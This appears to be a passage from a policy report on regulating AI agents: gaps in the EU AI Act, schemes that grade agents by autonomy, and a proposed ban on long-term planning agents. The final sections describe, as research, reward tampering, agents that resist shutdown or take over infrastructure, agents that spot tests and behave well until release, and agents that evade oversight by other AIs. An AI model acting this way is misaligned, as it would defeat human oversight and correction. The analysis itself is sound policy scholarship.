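How much data Article 10 covers depends on what "training data" means when a vendor builds on someone else's model. On a narrow reading, it means only the data the vendor used to adapt the model. The vendor might then carefully check a few thousand examples while most of the bias lies in data it has never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the term could also be read to include the model's original training data, which would oblige the model's developer to pass on information about where that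 data came from.

The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data afterwards. This requirement suits a test before launch better than repeated checks on an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

The Article 27 gap is surprising, because hiring is one of the Act's central high-risk uses. Apart from public bodies and public services, the assessment covers only certain credit and insurance uses. But the gap isn't specific to agents, since a private employer using ordinary CV-sorting software wouldn't have to make the assessment either. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that an agent may change its behaviour between assessments. Deployers must update the assessment when circumstances change, but they can do so only if someone notices the change.

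Article 50 is deliberately modest. The Commission published its final guidelines on the article in November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label shows people how content was made but not who is responsible for it. Other provisions go further by requiring the firm to tell the candidate that it is using a high-risk system to help decide, and by letting her ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affects her. If an agent chose its own method, the firm can explain only what it can reconstruct from the logs.

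The Code does little to address bias. Discrimination is not one of its mandatory risks, and the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a biased model that is only moderately capable could escape scrutiny altogether.

### Oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into technical checks, lists two for oversight: an operator must be able to take control at any time, and supervisors must be able to watch the system and intervene.

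These checks make sense for a system that someone is watching. The office agent could place forty orders before anyone looked, and the stop button would prevent further orders but not cancel the forty already placed. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that rolling back an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state. Once an email has been sent, there is no such state to restore. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in public bodies, where oversight relies on occasional approvals while agents work continuously across departments.

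Oversight also takes time, and firms buy agents to save time. A manager who has to approve all forty orders saves little time over placing them herself.

Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but not requiring deployers to implement what providers specify. On this reading, deployers only have to assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. This may be a little too strong, because Article 26 also obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, and a provider could write the oversight steps into those instructions. But it is unclear whether that would oblige a small deployer to set up a complicated monitoring system, even though the deployer is best placed to see what the agent is doing.

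The Code requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, but it gives almost no guidance on how to control an agent, apart from a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible.

### Artefacts, many hands and occasional checks

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates particular models and systems, while an agent's risk depends heavily on its surroundings, such as the accounts and tools it can reach. They point to laws in California and New York that impose duties on large developers instead of classifying each product. This avoids the problem but leaves out dangerous agents from small companies. They would rather regulate the environments where agents operate, partly through contract, tort and financial law. Their proposal is less convincing than their criticism of the Act because they leave its details to future work.

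The second is about responsibility. Philosophers of technology speak of a "many-hands problem" when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody knows or controls enough to answer for it. Suppose the hiring agent rejects nearly all the older applicants. One company trained the model, another built the agent around it, and a third runs the background-checking tool that the agent called. The firm connected the tool, and the manager wrote a vague instruction. Any of them might have contributed to the rejections, but none can see the whole process.

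The AI Act assigns duties to the main parties, but it relies on information passing from one to the next. A model's developer can report that the model performs well on most tasks, add general warnings about its limits, and leave the vendor with few ways to demand more. The company that supplies the background-checking tool may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, in which case the Act relies mostly on that company's contract with the high-risk system's provider. The AI Office may draft voluntary terms for such contracts. Even incident reports depend on someone establishing a causal link between the system and the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is spread across several companies.

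The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a model developer should assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, including owning a risk and providing assurance. A developer can do this because its management has authority over everyone involved, whereas no one has that authority over the model's developer, the vendor, the toolmaker and the firm together.

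One could reply that product law has traditionally dealt with long supply chains by making one company answer for the finished product, as a carmaker answers for its brakes. The Act does much the same with the provider of a high-risk system, which has the important advantage of making it clear whom to fine. But a carmaker can test the brakes before selling the car, while the agent's vendor may not know which tools a customer will connect.

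The third lesson concerns monitoring. Regulators get much of their information before a product goes on sale, when providers register high-risk systems or submit reports on their models. Afterwards, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific duty to report the results. They want regulators to be able to see how agents behave on a continuing basis. *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), an earlier announcement from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, introduced a brief in which the society's European policy committee sought ways to make AI oversight "continuous and dynamic".

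The AI Office has since been more active than this criticism might suggest. It issued its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some questions concerned how developers monitor their models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in the Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

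But an information request is only an occasional check, and the AI Office has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, employs 30 people, mainly to study the risks from agents. They put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Continuous monitoring would need many more specialists, whatever the law said.

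### What guidance could fix and what needs new law

Some of these gaps don't require legislation. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the committee writing the Act's technical standards to answer three questions about high-risk agents:

- How can a provider meet the human oversight duty when the agent acts autonomously?
- What does good data management look like when an agent keeps collecting personal data in different contexts?
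- How do accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks?

The standards were due in late 2026, about a year before the first high-risk duties apply, so there is still some time to use the answers.

They also ask the AI Office for guidance to developers of models with systemic risk, whose duties already apply. They want to know how far a developer must look into "foreseeable" uses of its model in agents, what adequate protection against loss of control would involve, and who should deal with harm that arises between agents when no single output is harmful. The Code may already cover harm between agents more fully than they acknowledge. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, reads it as requiring developers to evaluate collusion and to use techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. Gardhouse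 and colleagues read those techniques as examples that a developer may reject as unsuitable. Guidance from the Office could also settle this disagreement.

Guidance can't create duties that the Act doesn't contain. Gardhouse and colleagues don't draft amendments, but closing several of the gaps they identify would probably need them:

- an express duty on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify
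- fundamental rights assessments for private employers
- data governance under Article 10 that continues after the product goes on sale
- duties for companies that make tools for agents
- regular reports to regulators on how agents behave in use

They would also like the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that authorities already collect. This could probably begin without a new law, although it would need staff. They conclude by putting more weight on building regulators' expertise and capacity than on refining the legal text. This seems sensible, because an overworked regulator would gain little from more reports.

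### How far the general duties can stretch

Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties are general on purpose. Article 14 requires effective oversight through measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can choose measures that suit an agent and need not have someone watch a screen. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this case in detail, accepting that reacting to an agent's behaviour is often not enough but arguing that Article 14 is compatible with oversight that anticipates problems. If effective oversight of an agent requires anticipatory measures, providers already have a duty to design for them.

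The office agent's vendor could set a spending limit, hold each order for an hour before sending it, and require approval before the agent rejects a candidate. These controls would deal with most of the trouble over the forty orders, and the vendor could build them without a new law. Article 9 could also require the vendor to look for new risks as customers give the agent new kinds of work. Good records would help too. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later need to show which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

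This reply is strong where the Act specifies a result, as it does for oversight, robustness and risk management. The claim that Article 14 can't work for agents therefore seems overstated. The stop button is only one of the article's several measures, and a provider who relied on it alone would have trouble showing that oversight was effective.

The reply is weak where the Act specifies who has a duty or what the duty covers. Interpretation cannot make a private warehouse firm a public body under Article 27, or make a web page that the agent reads during a task part of its training data. Even a generous reading can leave it unclear who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* does not settle who should do the anticipatory work, and a provider and deployer could easily each expect the other to do it.

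General duties also leave a lot to the provider's judgement, because most high-risk systems need no outside approval before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even the technical standard on accuracy describes how to measure it without setting a minimum. One provider might decide that effective oversight means a spending limit while another chooses a weekly summary, and the regulator may not find out until something goes wrong. Standards written for agents would reduce this problem considerably.

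Even on the most generous interpretation, these duties apply only to agents in the high-risk tier. While the office agent is buying cardboard, its vendor has no duty under Article 9 to manage the agent's risks or under Article 14 to ensure that people can oversee it.

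## The view that agents should be graded by autonomy

Some researchers would close this gap by classifying an agent by how independently it works. The office agent could then have the same grade when it buys cardboard as when it ranks applicants, and its vendor could have duties in both cases. The five main schemes of this kind differ a good deal in what they grade and why. Only one would have a regulator use the grade to decide whether an agent may be deployed. The others are tools for courts, certifiers, developers or policymakers.

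Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort the agents they build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 0, a person does all the driving. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under those conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one.

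### Lessons from self-driving cars

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, applies this idea to agents. Its model is British law on self-driving cars, in which liability follows control. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally liable for the way a car drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the technology is responsible instead. A 2018 Act gives users similar protection against civil claims. An insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

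Interface proposes five levels for agents, based on how general the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how much access the agent has to outside tools:

- **Levels 1 and 2:** the agent does a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and the user is mostly liable.
- **Levels 3 and 4:** the agent makes more advanced decisions, perhaps with built-in checks such as approval for payments, and responsibility starts to move to developers.
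- **Level 5:** the agent pursues open-ended goals with broad access and little human intervention, and developers bear more of the liability.

(Interface is not quite consistent about level 3. Elsewhere in the brief, liability stays with the user up to that level and moves away only at levels 4 and 5.)

The scheme is mainly meant to help courts decide who should pay for harm. Interface suggests that level 5 agents might justify strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. It also thinks the levels could help legislators decide which systems a regulation should cover, and it asks whether level 5 agents should need authorisation in some contexts. But it doesn't assign each level a set of regulatory duties.

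The analogy with cars works better for liability than for risk tiers. Any car on a public road can kill somebody, so a regulator who knows who is in control knows most of what matters. Agents vary far more in the damage they can do. Interface acknowledges that cars operate in a more bounded domain than agents and pose a more obvious danger to life. It also notes that the 2024 Act requires vehicles to be authorised before they go on the road, while agents need no such authorisation. It adds that there was little evidence yet of how well the Act works.

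A rule that less control always means less liability would also create moral hazard, because the firm could avoid paying for the office agent's mistakes by never checking its work. Interface would therefore still hold users to a duty of care in choosing and deploying an agent.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more narrowly, as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang deliberately leave the agent's skill and tools out of the scale. To show that a developer can choose the level separately from skill and tools, they take one agent with a fixed model and toolset and ask it at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms. At level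 3, the agent writes the plan and asks the user which areas to explore further. At level 5, it produces a finished report, including its own data analysis, without asking the user anything.

| Level | User's role | How the user controls the agent | Example systems in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | OpenAI Operator |
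| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks, and can request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck, and approves consequential actions | Manus, Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The names of the roles can mislead. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role rather than the user's. "Collaborator" is level 3 on that scale and level 2 on this one, so a law that used the word would have to specify the scale.

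Feng and colleagues propose using their levels to certify agents. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test the agent and issue a certificate stating its maximum level. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one. The proposal does not make certificates compulsory or attach legal duties to them, although a regulator could do both.

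A certificate would hold only for particular tools and a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. The office agent's certificate could need renewing whenever the firm connected another supplier's portal. Feng and colleagues expect minor renewals to be quicker, but a vendor with thousands of customers might still find them hard to manage.

### Profiles instead of a single grade

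A scale that measures only the user's role leaves out much of what makes an agent risky. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore grades agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the generality of its skills.

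| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Can only observe | No goal | No useful ability |
| 1 | One automated task | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects through people, or larger ones in a simulation | One goal, through a longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
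| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Small physical effects, larger effects through people, or near-full control of a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Larger physical effects, or near-full control through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
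| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Near-full control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive domains |

The result is a profile of four scores for each system. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Claude model, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same properties when it has tools. The two have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can't affect anything except a game of Go.

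Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want these profiles to inform regulation, but they don't convert them into tiers. They suggest that periodic review might be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while an agent at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy would guide the safety requirements, and generality would help regulators decide whether rules should apply to one sector or to many.

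Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale is hard to apply to office work. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the agent affects the world only through people. An agent that pays a supplier through a bank's software doesn't fit any of these very well, because the money is real and no person comes between the agent and the payment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude with tools mostly in the mediated category, but note that it can also act more directly.

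A group at the University of Pavia has turned very similar dimensions into a procedure for developers. Fina's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Risk Management Framework* lists its four pillars as autonomy, efficacy, goal directedness and generality. The developer documents the agent and its intended use, identifies and reduces the risks, revises the assessment when the agent or its deployment changes, and assigns responsibility for decisions and oversight. The developer scores each risk separately instead of giving the agent one grade.

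In Fina's example, users of an agent that simulates human behaviour may grow attached to it and neglect real relationships. This risk scores high on autonomy because the agent starts interactions without approval, and high on goal directedness because it keeps generating new subgoals to hold the user's attention. The average across the four pillars falls in the high category. Measures such as telling users that the agent is a computer program and capping the depth of the relationship lower the risk to medium.

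This framework is for developers and sets no legal tier, although the group wants the law to change. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that the AI Act's model of risk assumes that a system has a defined purpose, a limited range of misuse and a manageable range of harms, and that agents violate all three assumptions.

Averaging Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels would be a poor way to set an agent's tier. An agent that runs a power station might score 4 for autonomy, 5 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, which averages 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools averages 3.25, so it would face stricter rules than the agent running the power station. A regulator could avoid this by putting any agent with high efficacy in a strict tier, whatever its other scores.

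### A limit on unsupervised steps

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, makes the only proposal of the five that would have a regulator make a decision about each agent. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly worried about catastrophes, including human extinction, and thinks existing rules rely too much on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

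Osogami accepts that training compute works fairly well for ordinary language models, which share a similar design and improve fairly predictably with more training. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the AI Act's threshold. But an agent can gain much of its ability after training, for instance by searching through many possible plans before it acts, which training compute does not measure.

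Osogami gives four reasons why it isn't enough to count the computation an agent uses while it works, called inference compute. Researchers know less about how performance grows with inference compute. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, which makes it more likely that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear what counts as a single run. And an agent that keeps learning can turn a long search into one quick step, so it later needs little computation to do the same thing.

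Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before it has to consult a person. Developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The regulator could then raise the limit gradually, accepting sequences of T actions once experience showed that all sequences of up to T − 1 of the remaining actions carried very low risk. The limit could count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and not internal reasoning.

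A developer or deployer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, a proposed limit on the number of steps, an explanation of how to count them, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Limits would differ between kinds of agent, such as those that control physical devices and those that write text.

The evidence would be hard to collect because nobody could test every sequence of actions. An agent with ten possible actions can combine them in 100 ways over two steps and in ten billion ways over ten. Osogami also concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk". The office agent could prepay a fraudulent supplier in one step, or read a thousand invoices without harming anybody. The limit is better suited to stopping an agent from slowly gaining control over its surroundings, which is what Osogami fears, than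 to preventing ordinary business losses. Osogami presents it as a starting point for research and a supplement to training compute.

### Kazakhstan's three classes

At least one country already grades AI systems in general by autonomy. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a law that the president signed on 17 November 2025, with effect from 18 January 2026 according to the accountancy firm EY (2025). Article 17 divides systems into three classes:

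- **Low autonomy:** the system offers recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice.
- **Medium autonomy:** the system makes decisions, but a person can correct or cancel them.
- **High autonomy:** the system makes decisions that a person cannot correct or cancel.

These autonomy classes have little effect so far, because no duty in the law depends on them. The same article separately sorts systems into three risk levels, according to what would happen if they failed or stopped working, and the documentation that owners must keep depends on a system's impact. The law leaves the rules for highly autonomous systems to other legislation. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reported a planned ban when the bill entered parliament, but the enacted text does not contain one.

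The Kazakh test also differs from the researchers' scales because it depends on whether a person can undo a decision, not whether she approved it. If the manager can still cancel the forty orders on Friday, the office agent has medium autonomy even though nobody saw the orders go out. If it makes payments that nobody can reverse, it might belong in the top class. This distinction is sensible, and the other schemes could give it more weight.

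### Grading the office agent

Feng and colleagues' levels and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles can disagree about which agent needs more attention. Imagine that the vendor sells three versions of the office agent. The unattended buyer orders supplies without asking, and the manager can only read its log or switch it off. The cautious buyer is identical except that it asks before placing each order. The price reporter also runs unattended, but all it can do is read prices and invoices and send the manager a weekly summary. Neither paper grades such a product, but these seem to be reasonable readings of the scales:

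| Version | Level in Feng and colleagues | Autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended buyer | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cautious buyer | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Price reporter | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Feng and colleagues' scale puts the price reporter, which sends a weekly price list, above the cautious buyer, which negotiates with suppliers and spends money whenever the manager clicks a button. The efficacy scale reverses this order. Feng and colleagues' order fits their scale's purpose, which is to measure the user's role rather than danger. But a regulator who turned their levels directly into tiers would put the strictest duties on the price reporter.

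A larger budget causes a similar disagreement. If the firm raises the cautious buyer's budget from €1,000 to €1 million, the buyer stays at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the manager's role hasn't changed. Its efficacy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the term, should probably rise, though they don't say how much more money that would take.

### When autonomy and danger come apart

The main objection to this view is that a very autonomous agent can be harmless, while an agent with hardly any autonomy can be dangerous. The price reporter illustrates half of this objection. Feng and colleagues give a clear example of a harmless autonomous agent, which does sums all day without supervision and has a calculator as its only tool. Voyager, which they place at level 5, plays the video game Minecraft.

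Dangerous agents with little autonomy are a bigger problem for a law that grades by autonomy, because its strictest duties would not cover them. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work, where an unsupervised mistake would do serious harm. If developers follow this sensible advice, an assistant that helps a doctor choose a dose will get the lowest grade, while an agent that plans holidays gets a high one. Software that ranks job applicants may also leave the final choice to a person, but the AI Act treats it as high-risk, with good reason.

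A low grade also assumes that the user makes the agent safer. This is false if the user is a criminal who approves every step of an attack, or a manager who approves forty orders without reading them. Feng and colleagues point out that in developers' safety tests, an agent that can earn money entirely on its own may look more dangerous than one that can't, but the risks are similar if the second agent needs only a simple approval to succeed.

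Interface expects autonomy levels to encourage developers to build better approval steps and other controls, to keep their products out of the top level. This is plausible, but developers would have the same incentive to add confirmation boxes that users don't read.

Most supporters of grading can accept the objection, because they don't propose using autonomy alone. Interface counts access to tools when it sets a level, Osogami's regulator would review the permitted actions along with the limit, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy separately. Khoo, Foo and Lee, two of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, start their framework with an agent's capabilities.

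A legislator could keep the Act's list of uses and add a test for autonomy within it. A system that ranks applicants would be high-risk at any level of autonomy, and one that also rejected them without review would be subject to extra duties. This would fit easily into the Act, which already requires oversight in proportion to autonomy. However, the test would not apply to the office agent while it buys cardboard, because that is not a listed use.

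Grading agents by both autonomy and access would work better than grading them by autonomy alone. An agent would enter a tier if it acted without approval and could also spend money, make contracts or change other people's systems, whatever its stated purpose. The tier would include the unattended buyer but not the price reporter. The buyer's vendor could take it out of the tier by capping its budget or requiring approval above a certain amount, and either change would make it safer. This seems to be the best version of the view. It would still miss the criminal who approves each step, so it could supplement the rules on models and uses but not replace them.

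It would also leave legislators a lot to settle. Even without the zero levels, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales allow 625 profiles, and a law would have to reduce these to a few categories with thresholds that a regulator could check. It is an open question whether anyone can measure autonomy well enough for that.

The firm can also change the agent's autonomy after buying it. If the law graded a product by the highest level of autonomy its settings allow, much as Feng and colleagues' certificates would, many ordinary office agents would fall into the top tier, including those whose owners approve every order. Grading each customer's settings instead would place the duties on whoever controls the agent, as Interface would want, but a small firm could then take on heavy new duties by changing one setting.

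## The view that long-term planning agents need a class of their own

Grading an agent is useful only if somebody can safely examine it first. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that nobody could safely examine the most capable agents, so the law should stop developers from building them. The computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote the short *Science* article with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield.

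Their proposal covers long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent built with reinforcement learning, a training method that gives software a numerical reward and strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. Cohen discussed the definition of long-term planning agents in a September 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast.

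The argument for a separate class has three premises:

1. An agent that plans well over long horizons to maximise its reward has an incentive to secure that reward against human interference.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could succeed.
3. Testing can't show that such an agent is safe. A test that gives it a real chance to escape control is dangerous, and a test that only pretends to is uninformative if the agent can tell the difference.

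Cohen and colleagues conclude that nobody should build such agents until researchers have some other way to show that they are safe.

### Why it pays to control the reward

Suppose a developer trains the office agent by rewarding it for the savings recorded in a spreadsheet. The agent could earn reward by finding cheaper cardboard or by editing the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet is always accurate during training, the agent's experience fits the hypothesis that it is rewarded for actual savings and the hypothesis that it is rewarded for the recorded number equally well. A capable agent could find out which is true by changing the number once.

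Researchers call this reward tampering. An agent planning over an afternoon might gain little from it, because an accountant would soon correct the figure. If the agent were planning over several years, its best plan would include preventing any accountant from doing so. In the extreme case, it would acquire extensive resources and take control of human infrastructure, even without any hostility towards people. As Cohen told the Center for AI Policy, the chance that something will interrupt the reward never falls to zero, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce it further.

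This argument comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and it depends on several conditions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, and it must gather information whenever that is worth the cost. It mustn't rule out from the start that tampering would bring high reward, and trying it mustn't be extremely costly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite that paper for the claim that tampering plus self-preservation is the optimal way to maximise reward, if it is feasible. (Cohen worked on both papers, so this is not independent support.)

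Milder versions of the problem are well documented. In an example Anthropic gives, an AI trained on a boat-racing game earned more reward by circling the checkpoints endlessly than by finishing the race. The program exploited a badly chosen reward but did nothing to stop anyone from correcting it.

*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post about the Science article, argues that Cohen and colleagues misunderstand reinforcement learning. In psychology, a reward makes the response that led to it more likely next time, and the learner need not value the reward. An agent trained this way might buy cheap cardboard because buying it worked before, without ever pursuing the number in the spreadsheet. An engineer would have to add self-interest deliberately, and could add a sense of morality too.

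Training with rewards doesn't have to produce an agent that seeks them, as the objection says. But the legal definition covers algorithms designed to compare plans by their expected results, and if the goal is reward, that design gives the agent an incentive to seek it. For other agents, Cohen argues that one which actively works out what brings reward will probably perform better in a complicated world. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what training will produce. The suggestion about morality looks weaker, because somebody would have to specify the morality. Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

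### Agents that do not maximise reward

An agent that doesn't seek reward may have a similar incentive. If its goal really is cheaper cardboard, it can't buy any after the manager switches it off, so staying on serves that goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, refers to theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are near-universal results of goal-directed optimisation.

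*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) extends the worry to any system that can automate large scientific projects. Such projects involve new and varied obstacles, and success depends on the outcome. The paper argues that a system that can do this work will pursue goals, and that current training methods will give it unintended ones. If so, a developer couldn't remove the danger just by avoiding explicit reward maximisation.

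An agent's planning horizon seems to matter more than its reward. An agent whose goal covers only today's order gains little by preventing its replacement tomorrow. Cohen has proposed a design based on this, which he calls "boxed myopic" AI. A person talks to the agent in a sealed room, and pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens. The agent maximises reward only within the current episode, so it has no reason to influence anything outside the room.

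This is a good reason to define the class by long-term planning. Defining it this way also lets developers stay out of the class by making their agents safer. But the boxed agent would be much less useful, as Cohen acknowledges, because it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. If the office agent were boxed, for example, it could hardly negotiate with packaging companies.

### Whether an agent could succeed

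The claim that a sufficiently capable agent could escape human control is close to true by definition. The important question for the law is how much capability is sufficient, and Cohen doesn't think the answer is fixed. People could make their institutions and infrastructure harder to take over, or they could drift into a world where an agent barely more intelligent than they are could take over.

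Bengio and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that researchers have identified routes to an irreversible loss of control and that nobody has proved these impossible. They rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. They add that many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%.

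That supports taking the risk seriously, but a legislator can't use it to decide where the class should begin. Before anyone built an agent, a regulator would need to know whether it could escape control, and the argument provides no way to estimate this.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

The testing problem is the most distinctive part of the argument. Crash tests are informative because a car can't change how it performs when it is being tested, whereas an agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until its developer releases it. Osogami adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a preset date, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't paying attention.

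Testers could try to fool the agent with a simulated company, bank and internet. Cohen expects this to work for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that it works on the most advanced agents available, and then an agent could recognise that it is in a simulation. The earlier results would not predict that agent's behaviour.

Having other AI systems supervise the agent may not solve the problem either. Some researchers hope to build a chain in which each system oversees one slightly more capable than itself. Cohen objects that if these systems are all reinforcement learners, the most capable one could take control of the rewards and set every system's to the maximum. The weaker overseers would then get more reward by doing nothing than by reporting the takeover.

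The testing argument seems strong against any law that accepts good behaviour in a test as sufficient proof of safety. Tests are still useful, because an agent that tries to escape from a simulation has shown that it is dangerous. A real opportunity is also fairly safe if the agent is too weak to exploit it, so testers can learn something from less capable versions, but they can't assume that a more capable version will behave the same way.

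The argument also does not rule out other kinds of evidence. A developer might prove something about an agent's design, or learn to read its plans from its internal workings. Cohen accepts that regulators should relax the ban if the theory improves, so his claim is about the current state of the science.

### What the law would prohibit

The ban would apply to a system that is both a long-term planning agent and "dangerously capable". Dangerous capabilities are those that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure. Under the article's test, which Osogami quotes, a system counts as dangerously capable if its developer trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The regulator would look at the resources used to train the agent because it couldn't trust a test of the finished product.

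CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the proposed rule for long-term planning agents (LTPAs) as "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The proposal would also place strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

Cohen and colleagues would combine the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production, to stop anyone from developing these agents unlawfully. The regulator has to learn about a project before it is finished, since a completed agent may already be dangerous. They suggest that officials list the dangerous capabilities and estimate what resources and training would produce them. To compare a project with those estimates, officials would need to know at least how much computing power the developer plans to use, which model it will start from and how it will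 train the agent.

The article gives no numerical threshold. According to Osogami, training compute is the only specific criterion it suggests. In the interview, Cohen called compute a crude measure and mentioned a limit of 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps "30 something". The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, so the choice of exponent could decide whether the ban covers existing models or none for many years.

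The ban would be stricter than the high-risk tier, which lets a company sell a system in the EU once it has met the Act's conditions. Under the ban, a dangerously capable planning agent would be unlawful regardless of its documentation or human oversight. Its intended purpose wouldn't matter either, since an agent built to buy cardboard could have the same incentives as one built to run a power station.

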